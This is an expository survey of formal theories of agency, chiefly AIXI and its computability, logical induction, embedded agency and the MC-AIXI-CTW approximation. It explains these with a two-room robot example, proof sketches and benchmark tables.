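# Which formal theories of agency can be computed and tested at useful scale

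## What it means to compute or test a theory of agency

A formal theory of agency is a mathematical account of what an agent is, how it should learn and choose, or how it fits into the world it acts on. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have produced several. The best known are AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an agent that weighs every computable environment at once; logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted; finite factored sets, a method for inferring the order of events from statistical data; and Cartesian frames, which describe the different places one might draw the line between an agent and its world. Two more recent lines of work use diagrams of cause and effect to detect agents and to recover what they know. The comparison leaves out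 other theories, including active inference, which explains behaviour as the avoidance of surprise, and infra-Bayesianism, which deals with worlds too complicated for the agent to model exactly.

A formal theory of agency would be useful because experience with today's AI systems may not carry over to stronger ones. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warn that a safety technique that works now but fails on more powerful systems could create a false sense of security. Trial and error cannot rule that out in advance, yet it is how engineers build current AI agents, according to Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*. The paper lists as an open question when a long-running agent will stay on its task. A good theory might answer that for systems nobody has built yet. But even a theory with good theorems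 is of limited use for safety unless someone can compute what it implies for a particular system and then test whether the implication holds.

### A robot in two rooms

A small robot can move between two rooms, left and right. One room has a charger, but the robot does not know which. Each minute the robot either stays or crosses, and a sensor then reports whether it is charging. The agent is the part of the model that chooses actions, here the robot's controller. The environment is the part that responds, here the rooms, the charger and the sensor. The response includes a reward, a number for the agent to accumulate, which here is one point for each minute of charging. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history of actions and responses it may have seen. Two examples are "stay until a minute passes without charge, then cross" and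 "stay for three minutes whatever happens, then cross".

Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy for the same task. Suppose the robot starts on the left, the charger is on the right and the task lasts ten minutes. Under the best policy, the robot crosses at once and collects ten points. If it waits three minutes before crossing, it collects seven, so its regret is three. A robot that doesn't know where the charger is can't guarantee zero regret, because whichever way it begins, the charger could be somewhere that makes its first move wrong.

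A causal graph represents the same scene as variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Loops are not allowed, so the robot's position can't have an arrow back to itself, and a graph of ten minutes needs ten copies of each changing variable. If we add a lamp that shines in the charger's room, the graph has arrows from the charger's location to the lamp, from the lamp to the room the robot picks, and from both the charger's location and the robot's room to the battery level. An intervention sets one variable by hand, which cuts the arrows leading into it and leaves the rest of the graph alone. Seeing the robot roll into the right-hand room is evidence that the charger is there, but carrying the robot into that room is not, because the lamp no longer determines where the robot goes.

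### A ladder of difficulty

Even for this robot, some questions are trivial and others are impossible to compute, and theories of agency span much the same range. The hardest questions are not even limit computable, which means that no program can always settle on the right answer, even if it can revise its guess any finite number of times. One example is whether the robot will visit the charger infinitely often when an arbitrary program with unlimited memory controls it. Suppose a forecasting program reads the controller's code and outputs a guess every minute. A controller can defeat it by running a copy of the forecaster on its own code. The robot then stays away from the charger while the current guess is "infinitely often" and keeps visiting it while the guess is "only finitely often". If the guesses ever settle, they settle on the wrong answer. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike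 and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI in its original form is not limit computable either.

A quantity is limit computable if some program produces guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even if the program never signals that they have settled. Whether the robot will ever reach the charger is limit computable in this sense. A program can simulate the robot, answer "no" until the first visit, and then switch to "yes". It changes its answer at most once and ends up right, but it never indicates that a "no" is final. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. Quantities that are not limit computable are beyond an ordinary computer and require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a program will stop. Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest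 program that produces a given object. It is limit computable because a search can keep finding shorter programs, though it cannot in general prove that none shorter remains. A version of AIXI modified to tolerate slightly suboptimal actions is also limit computable.

A problem is computable, in the strict sense, if some program produces the exact answer, or an answer to any requested precision, and then stops. Finding the best policy for the robot over a fixed number of minutes is computable, but the obvious method lists every possible future, and the number of futures grows exponentially with the number of minutes. With two actions and two sensor readings, each minute can go four ways, so a ten-minute task has about a million possible futures and an hour-long task has about 10^36.

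Sometimes a problem's structure makes it unnecessary to search the whole tree. If the robot knows where the charger is, nothing in its past matters except the room it is in now. A program can then work backwards from the last minute, evaluating two actions in each of two rooms for each minute, so the hour takes 240 evaluations. Computer scientists call this a Markov decision process, and solving one takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In general, once part of the world's state is hidden from the agent, even deciding whether some policy beats a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, and every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Leike and Hutter note that planning under hidden state is undecidable when the horizon is infinite.

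A polynomial-time procedure can still take far too long on a large language model. If the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, a model with a hundred billion parameters needs 10^33 steps. A machine doing 10^18 steps a second would take about thirty million years. Researchers can instead query the model a manageable number of times, or record its internal activity while it runs. An idea in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) leads to a test of this kind. The paper treats probabilities as prices for shares that pay a dollar if a statement is true. If the shares for a statement and its negation together are priced well under a dollar, a trader can buy both and profit without knowing what the statement means. Checking a language model for that inconsistency takes two queries per statement. So a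 consequence of a theory can be practical to test even when the theory's central object is impractical to compute.

### Four things that go by the name of implementation

"Implementation" can mean a formalisation, which is a version of a theory's proofs that a computer has checked line by line. *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, a library written in the proof language Lean, covers parts of Kolmogorov complexity theory. Its maintainers intend to keep it free of "sorry", the keyword that lets a Lean author omit a proof. Such a library establishes that theorems follow from definitions, but it does not calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of any particular object or test whether the definitions fit any real system.

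A toy program follows the definition exactly, on a case small enough to finish. For the two-room robot, it would start with two equally likely hypotheses, that the charger is on the left or on the right, then revise them after each sensor reading and search every possible future. Running it may reveal early that the definition leads to silly behavior. If it doesn't, the definition does what its author meant in that case. This is little evidence about larger cases, which may take a million times as much computation.

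Approximations can run in environments where the exact computation would never finish. They replace part of the ideal theory with something easier to compute, with or without a proved bound on the error. Several programs approximate AIXI this way. A good score in a maze or a game is evidence that an agent of that design can learn, but it is harder to tell how much the theory contributed, because the substitute might have done as well in some other design. A defender of the theory can also always blame a bad score on the substitute. A proved error bound would reduce this uncertainty, as would running the same program without the theory's distinctive part.

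Finally, researchers can take measurements on trained systems that the theory had no part in building, such as the two-query check on a language model. Of the four, only this can show whether a theory describes the AI systems people use. It needs a testable prediction, which is a statement about finite, observable behaviour that the theory implies and that could turn out false. It also needs a translation from the theory's terms into things an experimenter can measure, and this is the least reliable step. For example, an experimenter has to decide whether an agent's "probability" means the number a model writes when asked, the weight it puts on the word "yes", or something in its internal activity. When a prediction fails, either the theory or the translation may be wrong.

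### Norms and descriptions

What counts as a theory's failure depends on the kind of claim it makes. A normative theory is about how an ideal agent should reason, while a descriptive theory is about what real agents are like. If the standard is minimising regret, the robot that waits three minutes makes a mistake. A thousand robots that all wait three minutes would discredit the claim that robots of this kind minimise regret, but not the standard itself.

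Support for a normative theory comes from argument. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) starts from demands on an agent's outward behaviour, including rationality and consistency over time. It derives Solomonoff induction, the theory of prediction inside AIXI, from these demands, then extends the derivation to AIXI itself. Anyone who accepts the demands has a reason to accept AIXI as an ideal. The evidence against a normative theory consists of cases where nobody should follow it. Garrabrant and colleagues give such a case against ordinary probability theory. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since that is a mathematical truth, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and a consequence must be at least as probable as its premise. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 without having calculated it, which is a poor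 standard for a reasoner with limited time.

Descriptive theories can be tested against observations in the usual way. In *Agent foundations*, a post about the research field of that name, Alex Altair (2025) contrasts the classical picture of science, where correct predictions of new observations validate a theory, with that of mathematics, where theorems need only follow from axioms. Altair thinks the field doesn't really fit either picture.

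The distinction is easy to lose when researchers use an ideal to forecast real systems. AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation that announced its launch in 2026, works from the belief that agents trained by reward over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. Its founders concede that the claim needs to be more rigorous. A commenter on the announcement found it plausible that one can define, in theory, a sequence of agents converging to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to accept the empirical claim that AI systems trained by popular methods will converge in this way. The commenter argued that developers use reward as a signal to elicit the behaviour they want, mostly over short episodes, whereas AIXI tries to maximise reward over its whole history. The empirical claim is the one that matters for safety and the one that an experiment could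 refute.

### Whether an ideal has to run

Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent must at least be limit computable, or it "would be useless to guide practical research". An ideal can meet that standard and still be unusable in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues defend logical induction as an ideal of this kind, and state that logical inductors are not for practical use. They compare it with Solomonoff's theory rather than with belief propagation, an efficient method for approximate reasoning in networks of variables. Solomonoff's predictor considers all computable hypotheses, weighted by simplicity, and no computer can run it. But its basic pattern of consulting a set of experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will supply a similar pattern for reasoning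 about unproved mathematical claims. They also expect engineers to find it easier to make a shortcut reliable when they can relate it to an ideal with known good behaviour. AIXI Labs adds that artificial intelligence has always used learned shortcuts on problems that are intractable in the worst case, so a demand for efficient, provably correct algorithms would exclude most of what works.

This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses a theory merely because it cannot be run. The historical example is weaker than it looks, because later methods can resemble Solomonoff's predictor without deriving from it; a statistician could arrive at weighted voting independently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, grants that the theory around AIXI is arguably not the main driver of modern AI. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately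 yield a recipe for a combustion engine. But thermodynamics does set a ceiling on the efficiency of a particular heat engine, calculated from two measurable temperatures. An ideal of agency could be useful in the same way, without ever being run, if it implied something measurable about a particular system.

### Agents inside their worlds

Several of the theories respond to the problem of embedded agency. The two-room model places the controller outside the rooms, connected to them only through actions and sensor readings, while a real controller is a chip in a robot in a building. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than the world it has to model, can reason about and alter itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as its surroundings. Familiar formulas then fail. A robot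 that has read its own program and knows it will stay gives crossing a probability of zero, so calculating the expected reward given that it crosses means dividing by zero. AIXI has a related defect. It considers only environments that are computable in a broad sense, but AIXI itself is not computable in that sense, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans and colleagues, extends the theory to agents that can reason about other agents as powerful as themselves.

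## AIXI and why no computer can run it

AIXI combines a rule for planning with the theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards to that theory in 2000. The result defines an agent in one formula, with no limit on how long the agent may compute before it acts.

### Predicting with every program

Suppose the two-room robot's sensor emits a 1 for each minute of charge and a 0 for each minute without. Solomonoff's method predicts the next bit using every program that could have produced the bits so far. Fair coin flips supply the input to a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The flips produce a program p with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. The probability of a string x, written M(x), is the sum of these probabilities over all programs whose output begins with x. The predicted probability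 that a 1 comes after x is M(x1)/M(x).

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Suppose a 20-bit program prints 1 and 0 alternately forever, while a 30-bit program alternates for an hour and then prints only zeros. Both fit the first hour of data, but the shorter one has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight, so between these two the method gives continued alternation a much higher probability. If only zeros follow, the shorter program no longer fits the data and drops out of the sum.

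One can also average over sources of bits instead of single programs. A source ν gives a probability to every string and may be random, like a charger that works three minutes in four. The universal mixture is ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), where the sum runs over all sources that are computable in a broad sense and K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν. For sequence prediction, the two definitions agree up to a constant factor (*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, 2026). In both, the probabilities of the possible next bits can add up to less than one, because some programs stop after a few bits or run forever without printing any more.

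*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) gives the guarantee that makes the mixture attractive. If the bits come from any computable source μ, the expected squared difference between the mixture's prediction and the true probability, summed over all steps, is less than ln 2 × K(μ) plus a constant. For a source whose shortest description is 1,000 bits long, K(μ) is 1,000 and the bound is about 693 plus the constant. Because this bound holds over an infinite sequence, the expected error must approach zero.

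No computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can write a program that repeatedly runs the predictor on the sequence so far, finds a next bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less, and adds that bit to the sequence. The resulting sequence is computable because a program generates it, yet the predictor never gives the true next bit a probability above one half.

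### From prediction to action

A robot that acts needs predictions that depend on what it does. Hutter therefore lets each program read the agent's actions and print what the agent perceives. At step k AIXI takes the action

```
a_k  =  argmax    Σ     max      Σ     …   max    Σ    (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m)
          a_k    e_k   a_k+1   e_k+1       a_m   e_m

ξ(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m)  =  Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),  over all programs q with q(a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m
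```

Here a_i is the action at step i, and e_i is the percept that follows, which consists of an observation and a reward r_i. The agent's last step is m. Each q is a candidate environment, a program that turns a list of actions into a list of percepts, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The second line is the universal mixture again, now for environments that respond to actions. In the first line, each Σ sums over the possible percepts at one step, weighted by the mixture, and each max picks the best action given everything the agent has seen before that step. "Argmax" returns the action that achieves the maximum rather than the maximum itself.

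For the steps before k, the formula uses the actions and percepts that actually occurred. AIXI learns only by excluding programs that would have printed a different percept at any past step. The formula has no separate term for curiosity, so the robot crosses the corridor to look for the charger only if the programs in which looking leads to more reward carry enough weight. If the agent has no last step, a discount that shrinks later rewards replaces m.

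The formula weights programs by their length, regardless of how long they take to run. Hutter (2003) illustrates this in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* with a message encrypted under RSA, a cipher whose public key is the product of two large primes. A short program can factor the key and read the message, but it would take impractically long to finish. Because the program is so short, it has a high weight from the start, and AIXI needs very little experience to learn the task. AIXI is an ideal of learning from as little experience as possible, with no limit on computation.

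### How far beyond a computer

A program can approximate M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and whenever one prints something that begins with x, it adds that program's weight to a running total. The total never falls, but there is no general way to tell how much it will still rise. A prediction is harder to compute because it divides one such total by another, and the ratio can move either way. Leike and Hutter report that the ratio is limit computable and no better. If the definition excludes programs that eventually stop printing, the result is not even limit computable, because no program can determine in general whether another will keep printing forever. The proofs are in a companion paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015).

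AIXI inherits these difficulties. Leike and Hutter prove that it is not computable, whatever the universal machine. Their proof assumes that some program computes AIXI's policy. One can then write an environment that runs a copy of that program, gives no reward as long as the agent does what the copy does, and gives full reward forever after the agent first deviates. While AIXI follows the program, it would learn to expect no reward from continuing. But this environment is also a program, so it has some positive weight w in the mixture, and deviating is worth at least w. Once the expected reward from continuing falls below w, AIXI has to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

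Two further features of the definition make AIXI harder to compute. First, to choose the best action exactly, the agent must determine whether two actions have precisely equal value, and ever better approximations may never settle that. Accepting any action within some small ε of the best avoids this problem. Second, Hutter's original definition for an infinite lifetime counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and then no further reward, forever, the original agent chooses the second. Leike and Hutter's alternative definition counts every reward the agent receives.

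| Version of AIXI | Exactly best actions | Actions within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | Not computable; limit computability left open | Limit computable |
| Infinite lifetime, original definition | Not limit computable on some universal machines | Not limit computable on some universal machines |
| Infinite lifetime, every reward counted | Not computable; limit computability left open | Limit computable |

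The ε can also shrink towards zero over the agent's lifetime, at any computable rate, so little optimality is lost. But limit computability is a much weaker property than computability. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine on which a near-optimal agent would solve the halting problem. After an observation that names a program, one action gives half the maximum reward forever. The other gives the maximum reward if the program ever halts, and otherwise the world ends. Any agent whose value stays within a ninth of the optimum must choose the second action if and only if the program halts.

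Near-optimal planning is computable if the agent knows the true environment, the environment always produces another percept, and the discount function is computable. The mixture over unknown environments therefore makes near-optimal AIXI uncomputable, while planning adds only the exponential computation needed to search possible futures.

Leike and Hutter regard the limit-computable version as the perfect agent they were looking for. Sterkenburg doubts that limit computability makes a predictor usable. To get a prediction, the user has to stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If no computable rule does, the user needs an ability that computers lack. The universal guarantee therefore holds only in the limit. Hutter made a related concession in 2000, when he described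 AIXI's convergence as extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

### AIXItl and its price

Hutter's own remedy is AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A program could win by overestimating, so AIXItl admits only programs with a formal proof that their estimates never exceed their true expected reward under the mixture. To find them, it checks every string of a chosen length, l_P bits, to see whether it is a valid proof. It then discards programs longer than l bits and stops any that exceed t steps.

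Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as any program that meets the same limits and has a proof short enough for the search to find. The comparison uses each program's estimate of its own future reward, so a program that acts well but can't support a high estimate gets no credit. Programs must also be able to continue from one another's moves, which Hutter notes is usually hard when taking over another player's chess strategy mid-game.

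Choosing each action takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. At a program length of l = 100 bits, about twelve characters of ordinary text, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs. If each may run for t = 1,000 steps, a machine doing 10^18 steps a second needs about forty million years to choose one action. A hundred bits is hardly enough for an interesting program, and each additional bit doubles the time.

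The search for proofs comes first and takes on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, where l_P is the maximum proof length. A proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. If l_P is 1,000 bits, the search takes about 10^307 steps. Hutter acknowledges that this one-time setup typically takes far longer than the rest and that a direct implementation is possible, at best, for toy environments. He still considers it progress to have reduced artificial intelligence to questions of computation. That is true in a sense, but the construction doesn't help answer those questions because it relies on exhaustive search. Programs that do run, such as MC-AIXI-CTW, replace the mixture over all programs with a much smaller one, and other researchers train neural networks to imitate universal prediction.

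### A prior that stops exploration

Both M and K depend on the choice of universal machine, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes both K and the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence by at most a constant. These constants depend on the two machines and can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg also points out that two universal predictors need not converge to the same predictions on every sequence.

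An agent is in a worse position than a predictor because its actions determine what it observes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no comparable guarantee exists for AIXI. Their main example is the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy π, they define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows π. If the agent deviates, it enters what they call hell, where the reward is zero forever. They then define a new mixture that gives weight 1/2 to this environment and ε/2 to the ordinary mixture. The new mixture is still universal because it gives every environment some weight.

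Suppose the policy is "always stay", ε is 0.01, and the robot starts in a room whose charger works one minute in ten. The charger in the other room always works. As long as the robot stays, the ordinary mixture and the hell environment predict the same percepts, so nothing it sees can shift its belief between them. It remains about 99% confident that crossing leads to zero reward forever. Crossing is therefore worth at most 0.0099, even if the ordinary mixture predicts perfect charging in the other room. Staying is worth about 0.1, so the robot never finds the better charger. It would explore only if the expected value of staying fell to around 0.01.

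Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the dogmatic machine is an unnatural choice, but it is hard to define "natural" in a way that rules it out. One proposal is to require that the machine and some standard machine can simulate each other using short translation programs. The dogmatic machine meets this requirement when the policy is simple, because the standard machine can then simulate it with a short translation program, and it needs at most 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs when ε is 0.01. The requirement also presupposes a standard machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to avoid this by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist.

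*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests judging a prior relative to an "information vantage point", roughly the information a predictor starts from. Relative to that starting point, a rival predictor can beat Solomonoff induction only to the extent that it has information about the data built in. This is a reasonable defence of the prior for prediction, but not for the robot, because the robot never collects the data that would correct it.

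The dogmatic prior seriously weakens the claim that AIXI predicts anything about real agents. Leike and Hutter show that for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is uniquely optimal under some universal prior, at least along the histories that the policy itself produces. No finite record of behaviour could therefore show that a system isn't AIXI. With a suitably chosen prior, even a system that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score on the intelligence measure that AIXI maximises. AIXI Labs' forecast that trained agents will converge towards AIXI therefore has little content until somebody specifies a prior. Even then, nobody could compute AIXI's actions to compare them with those of trained agents.

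Some weaker results hold for every universal prior. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, though not of those it avoids. It also succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward, because the threat of later punishment then can't deter it. In principle, one could look for accurate predictions of this kind in a trained system. They would be weak evidence for AIXI, since many other learners also come to predict what they regularly observe, and the theory sets no time limit for the errors to shrink.

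One can also change the agent, as Tor Lattimore did with BayesExp. It adds bursts of deliberate exploration, and its average performance converges to the best possible in every computable environment, whichever universal machine is used. Leike and Hutter later found a limit-computable version. They have doubts about this standard of performance, because an agent can meet it by falling into an inescapable trap, where even the best possible performance is poor. BayesExp also has to explore by taking actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous, which would be undesirable in a real robot.

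### AIXI inside its own world

AIXI acts on its world from outside, like the controller in the two-room model. One way to put the agent inside is to treat actions and percepts as a single sequence and let the universal mixture predict all of it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses this version under the name joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that it fails.

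In the simple test environment, each percept is a copy of the action just before it. Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns this rule whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter show that the joint mixture fails to learn it for some sequences of actions, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of true percepts falls towards zero. The actions in such a sequence follow no computable pattern. The joint mixture treats actions as part of the data, so each of its programs has to account for them as well as for the copying rule.

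The failure disappears if one rescales the mixture at every step so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to one. The rescaled mixture learns every deterministic environment, for any sequence of actions under which the environment keeps producing percepts. So in the copying example, the lost probability had gone to programs that stop producing output, not to wrong predictions. Whether rescaling also works for random environments is an open problem.

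In these proofs, an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assumed this because AIXI's mixture doesn't include AIXI itself. But joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce the sequences the proofs rely on. The theorems show that its beliefs can go wrong, but they don't settle whether it would behave badly.

A more thorough repair gives the agent hypotheses that include agents like itself. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, even when those programs consult the same oracle. The oracle avoids paradox by answering at random when either definite answer would make itself false. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on this with agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, themselves included, and predict their own next action along with the next percept. Since the true universe is now among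 the hypotheses, their predictions converge to the truth, even when the other agents are learning about them.

Predicting its own actions changes how an agent chooses. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one program each decide whether to cooperate. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that considers only what its choice will cause defects, because it can't influence its twin. An agent that predicts itself treats its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose, so it can expect its twin to cooperate if it does. The simplicity prior supports this reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

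The self-predicting agents are a little easier to compute than AIXI in one respect. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a suitable reflective oracle is limit computable, and so are the optimal strategies that rely on it. Exact AIXI has no such result. But a version of AIXI within ε of optimal was already limit computable, so the new result improves elegance more than it extends what can be computed. Sterkenburg's objection still applies, because any computable rule for stopping the approximation loses the guarantee.

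Self-prediction could also shorten planning, because an agent that can predict its own later actions doesn't have to optimise over them. Self-AIXI, an earlier agent of this type, maximises only over its next action and uses its self-model to predict the rest. This saving depends on having the predictor, which no computer can run. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that agents built on large pretrained models also predict actions and percepts together. Researchers could therefore test the theory's claim about cooperation between copies on existing models, without computing the ideal agent. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because a language model's training data may include discussions of the twin prisoner's dilemma.

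*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the unlimited agent with a finite machine inside a larger computation, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. The agent is always smaller than its world and can never finish learning it. Its goal is to keep its future behaviour complex yet predictable from its past. The formal definition of this goal uses Kolmogorov complexity, so it isn't computable either, and the experiments use a neural network's prediction error instead. Standard nonlinear deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while deep linear networks did better as they grew larger.

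## AIXI approximations that run

MC-AIXI-CTW is the best-known program built directly from AIXI's formula. It first appeared in a 2009 preprint, followed by a journal version in 2011. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) keeps the formula's structure but replaces its two intractable parts. It uses a mixture over prediction trees instead of all programs, and a random sample of futures instead of an exhaustive search. MC-AIXI-CTW is still the clearest example of what it takes to make AIXI run, though deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward, has long since overtaken it.

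### Context tree weighting

The first replacement is a data-compression algorithm that Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995. It predicts each bit in a sequence, such as the robot's sensor readings, from the bits just before it. A prediction tree branches on the most recent bit, then perhaps on the one before that, and so on until it reaches a leaf. Each leaf stores how many zeros (a) and ones (b) have followed the recent bits that lead to it, and gives a probability of (b + ½)/(a + b + 1) that the next bit is a 1.

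Nobody knows in advance how much of the past a tree should use, so the algorithm averages over every tree up to some depth D. Each tree is either a single leaf or a branching point with two trees of depth at most D − 1 below it, so the number of trees is N(D) = N(D − 1)² + 1, with N(0) = 1. The first six values are 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330. At a depth of 96, which Veness and colleagues used for several of their tests, the number of trees has about 10^28 digits.

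The average is cheap because the trees share their parts. The algorithm keeps one full tree of depth D and stores counts at every node, not only at the leaves. A new bit changes the counts on a single path from the root to a leaf, which has D + 1 nodes. The algorithm then recalculates one number, W, for each node on that path, starting at the bottom:

```
node at full depth:   W  =  E
any other node:       W  =  ½ E  +  ½ W₀ W₁
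```

E is the probability of all the bits that have arrived at the node, computed from the node's own counts, and W₀ and W₁ are the values of W at the two nodes below. The two halves correspond to stopping at this node or branching once more. At the root, W is exactly the weighted average over all the trees.

A small example shows that the shortcut works. Suppose the sensor reads 1, 0, 0, 1 and the depth is 2. The first two bits serve only as context, so the bits to predict are 0 and then 1. There are five possible trees. The single leaf has weight ½ and gives the two bits a probability of ½ × ¼ = ⅛. The other four trees have weight ⅛ each. Two of them also use the second-to-last bit when the last bit is 0, which puts the two bits in different leaves and gives them a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. The other two put both bits in the same leaf and give them ⅛. The weighted average is 5/32. The recursion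 gives the same answer without listing any trees. W is 3/16 at the node for "last bit 0" and 1 at the node for "last bit 1", which has no data, so at the root W = ½ × ⅛ + ½ × 3/16 × 1 = 5/32.

Trees with more nodes get less weight, so tree size plays the role that Kolmogorov complexity plays in AIXI. To turn the compressor into a model of an environment, Veness and colleagues add the agent's actions to the context without predicting them, and use a separate context tree for each bit of the percept. Their version of Pac-Man has 24 bits of observation and reward per step, so each step requires updating about 2,600 nodes, however long the agent has been playing.

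### Monte Carlo tree search

The second replacement adapts UCT, a search method that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006 and that soon proved itself in computer Go. The program imagines one future at a time. It picks an action, draws a percept at random from the context trees' prediction, picks another action, and continues up to a fixed horizon of m steps. It remembers the histories it has imagined, and whenever it returns to one of them it takes the action with the highest score:

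```
score(a)  =  V(a)  +  C · √( log T / T(a) )
```

V(a) is the average total reward from earlier simulations that took action a at this point, scaled to between 0 and 1. T counts the simulations that have passed through this point, and T(a) counts those that then took a. The second term favours rarely tried actions, and the constant C sets how strongly. Once a simulation leaves the remembered part of the tree, the program chooses actions at random until the horizon. It then updates the averages along the path with the total reward. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average.

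During a simulation, the program updates the context trees as if the imagined percepts were real, then reverses the updates afterwards. The estimated value of an action can therefore include the benefit of the information it brings, as in AIXI, provided that the information increases reward within m steps. As the number of simulations grows without limit, the averages converge to the result of a full search. In tic-tac-toe with a horizon of nine, a naive full search would cover more than 10^47 sequences of actions and observations, but the agent played well with 2,500 simulations per move.

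### Eight small tasks and Pac-Man

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks without giving it the rules. In Tiger, one of two doors hides gold and the other hides a tiger. The agent can listen for the tiger, with 85% accuracy, in exchange for a small loss of reward. In Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting in a chair, and must stand up before opening a door. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. Kuhn poker is a simplified poker with three cards.

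After each learning phase, the team switched off random exploration and averaged the agent's reward over 5,000 steps. The table gives the resources the agent needed for near-optimal play on an eight-core workstation. The last column comes from a simpler planner that uses the same context trees and number of simulations, but compares only the possible first moves and plays at random after that.

| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Reward per step, tree search | Reward per step, simpler planner |
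|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
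| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Kuhn poker, a player in the agent's seat can win at most 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per round on average against a perfect opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the best plan is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper once. This plan earns 0.25 per step, and the agent earned the same.

The simpler planner did about as well on most of the tasks, so accurate prediction mattered more there than deep planning. The exception was Extended Tiger, where standing up is pointless if the agent then opens doors at random, so a planner that assumes random play has reason to stay seated. The simpler planner scored −0.97 per step on this task, close to the −1 an agent would get by always listening.

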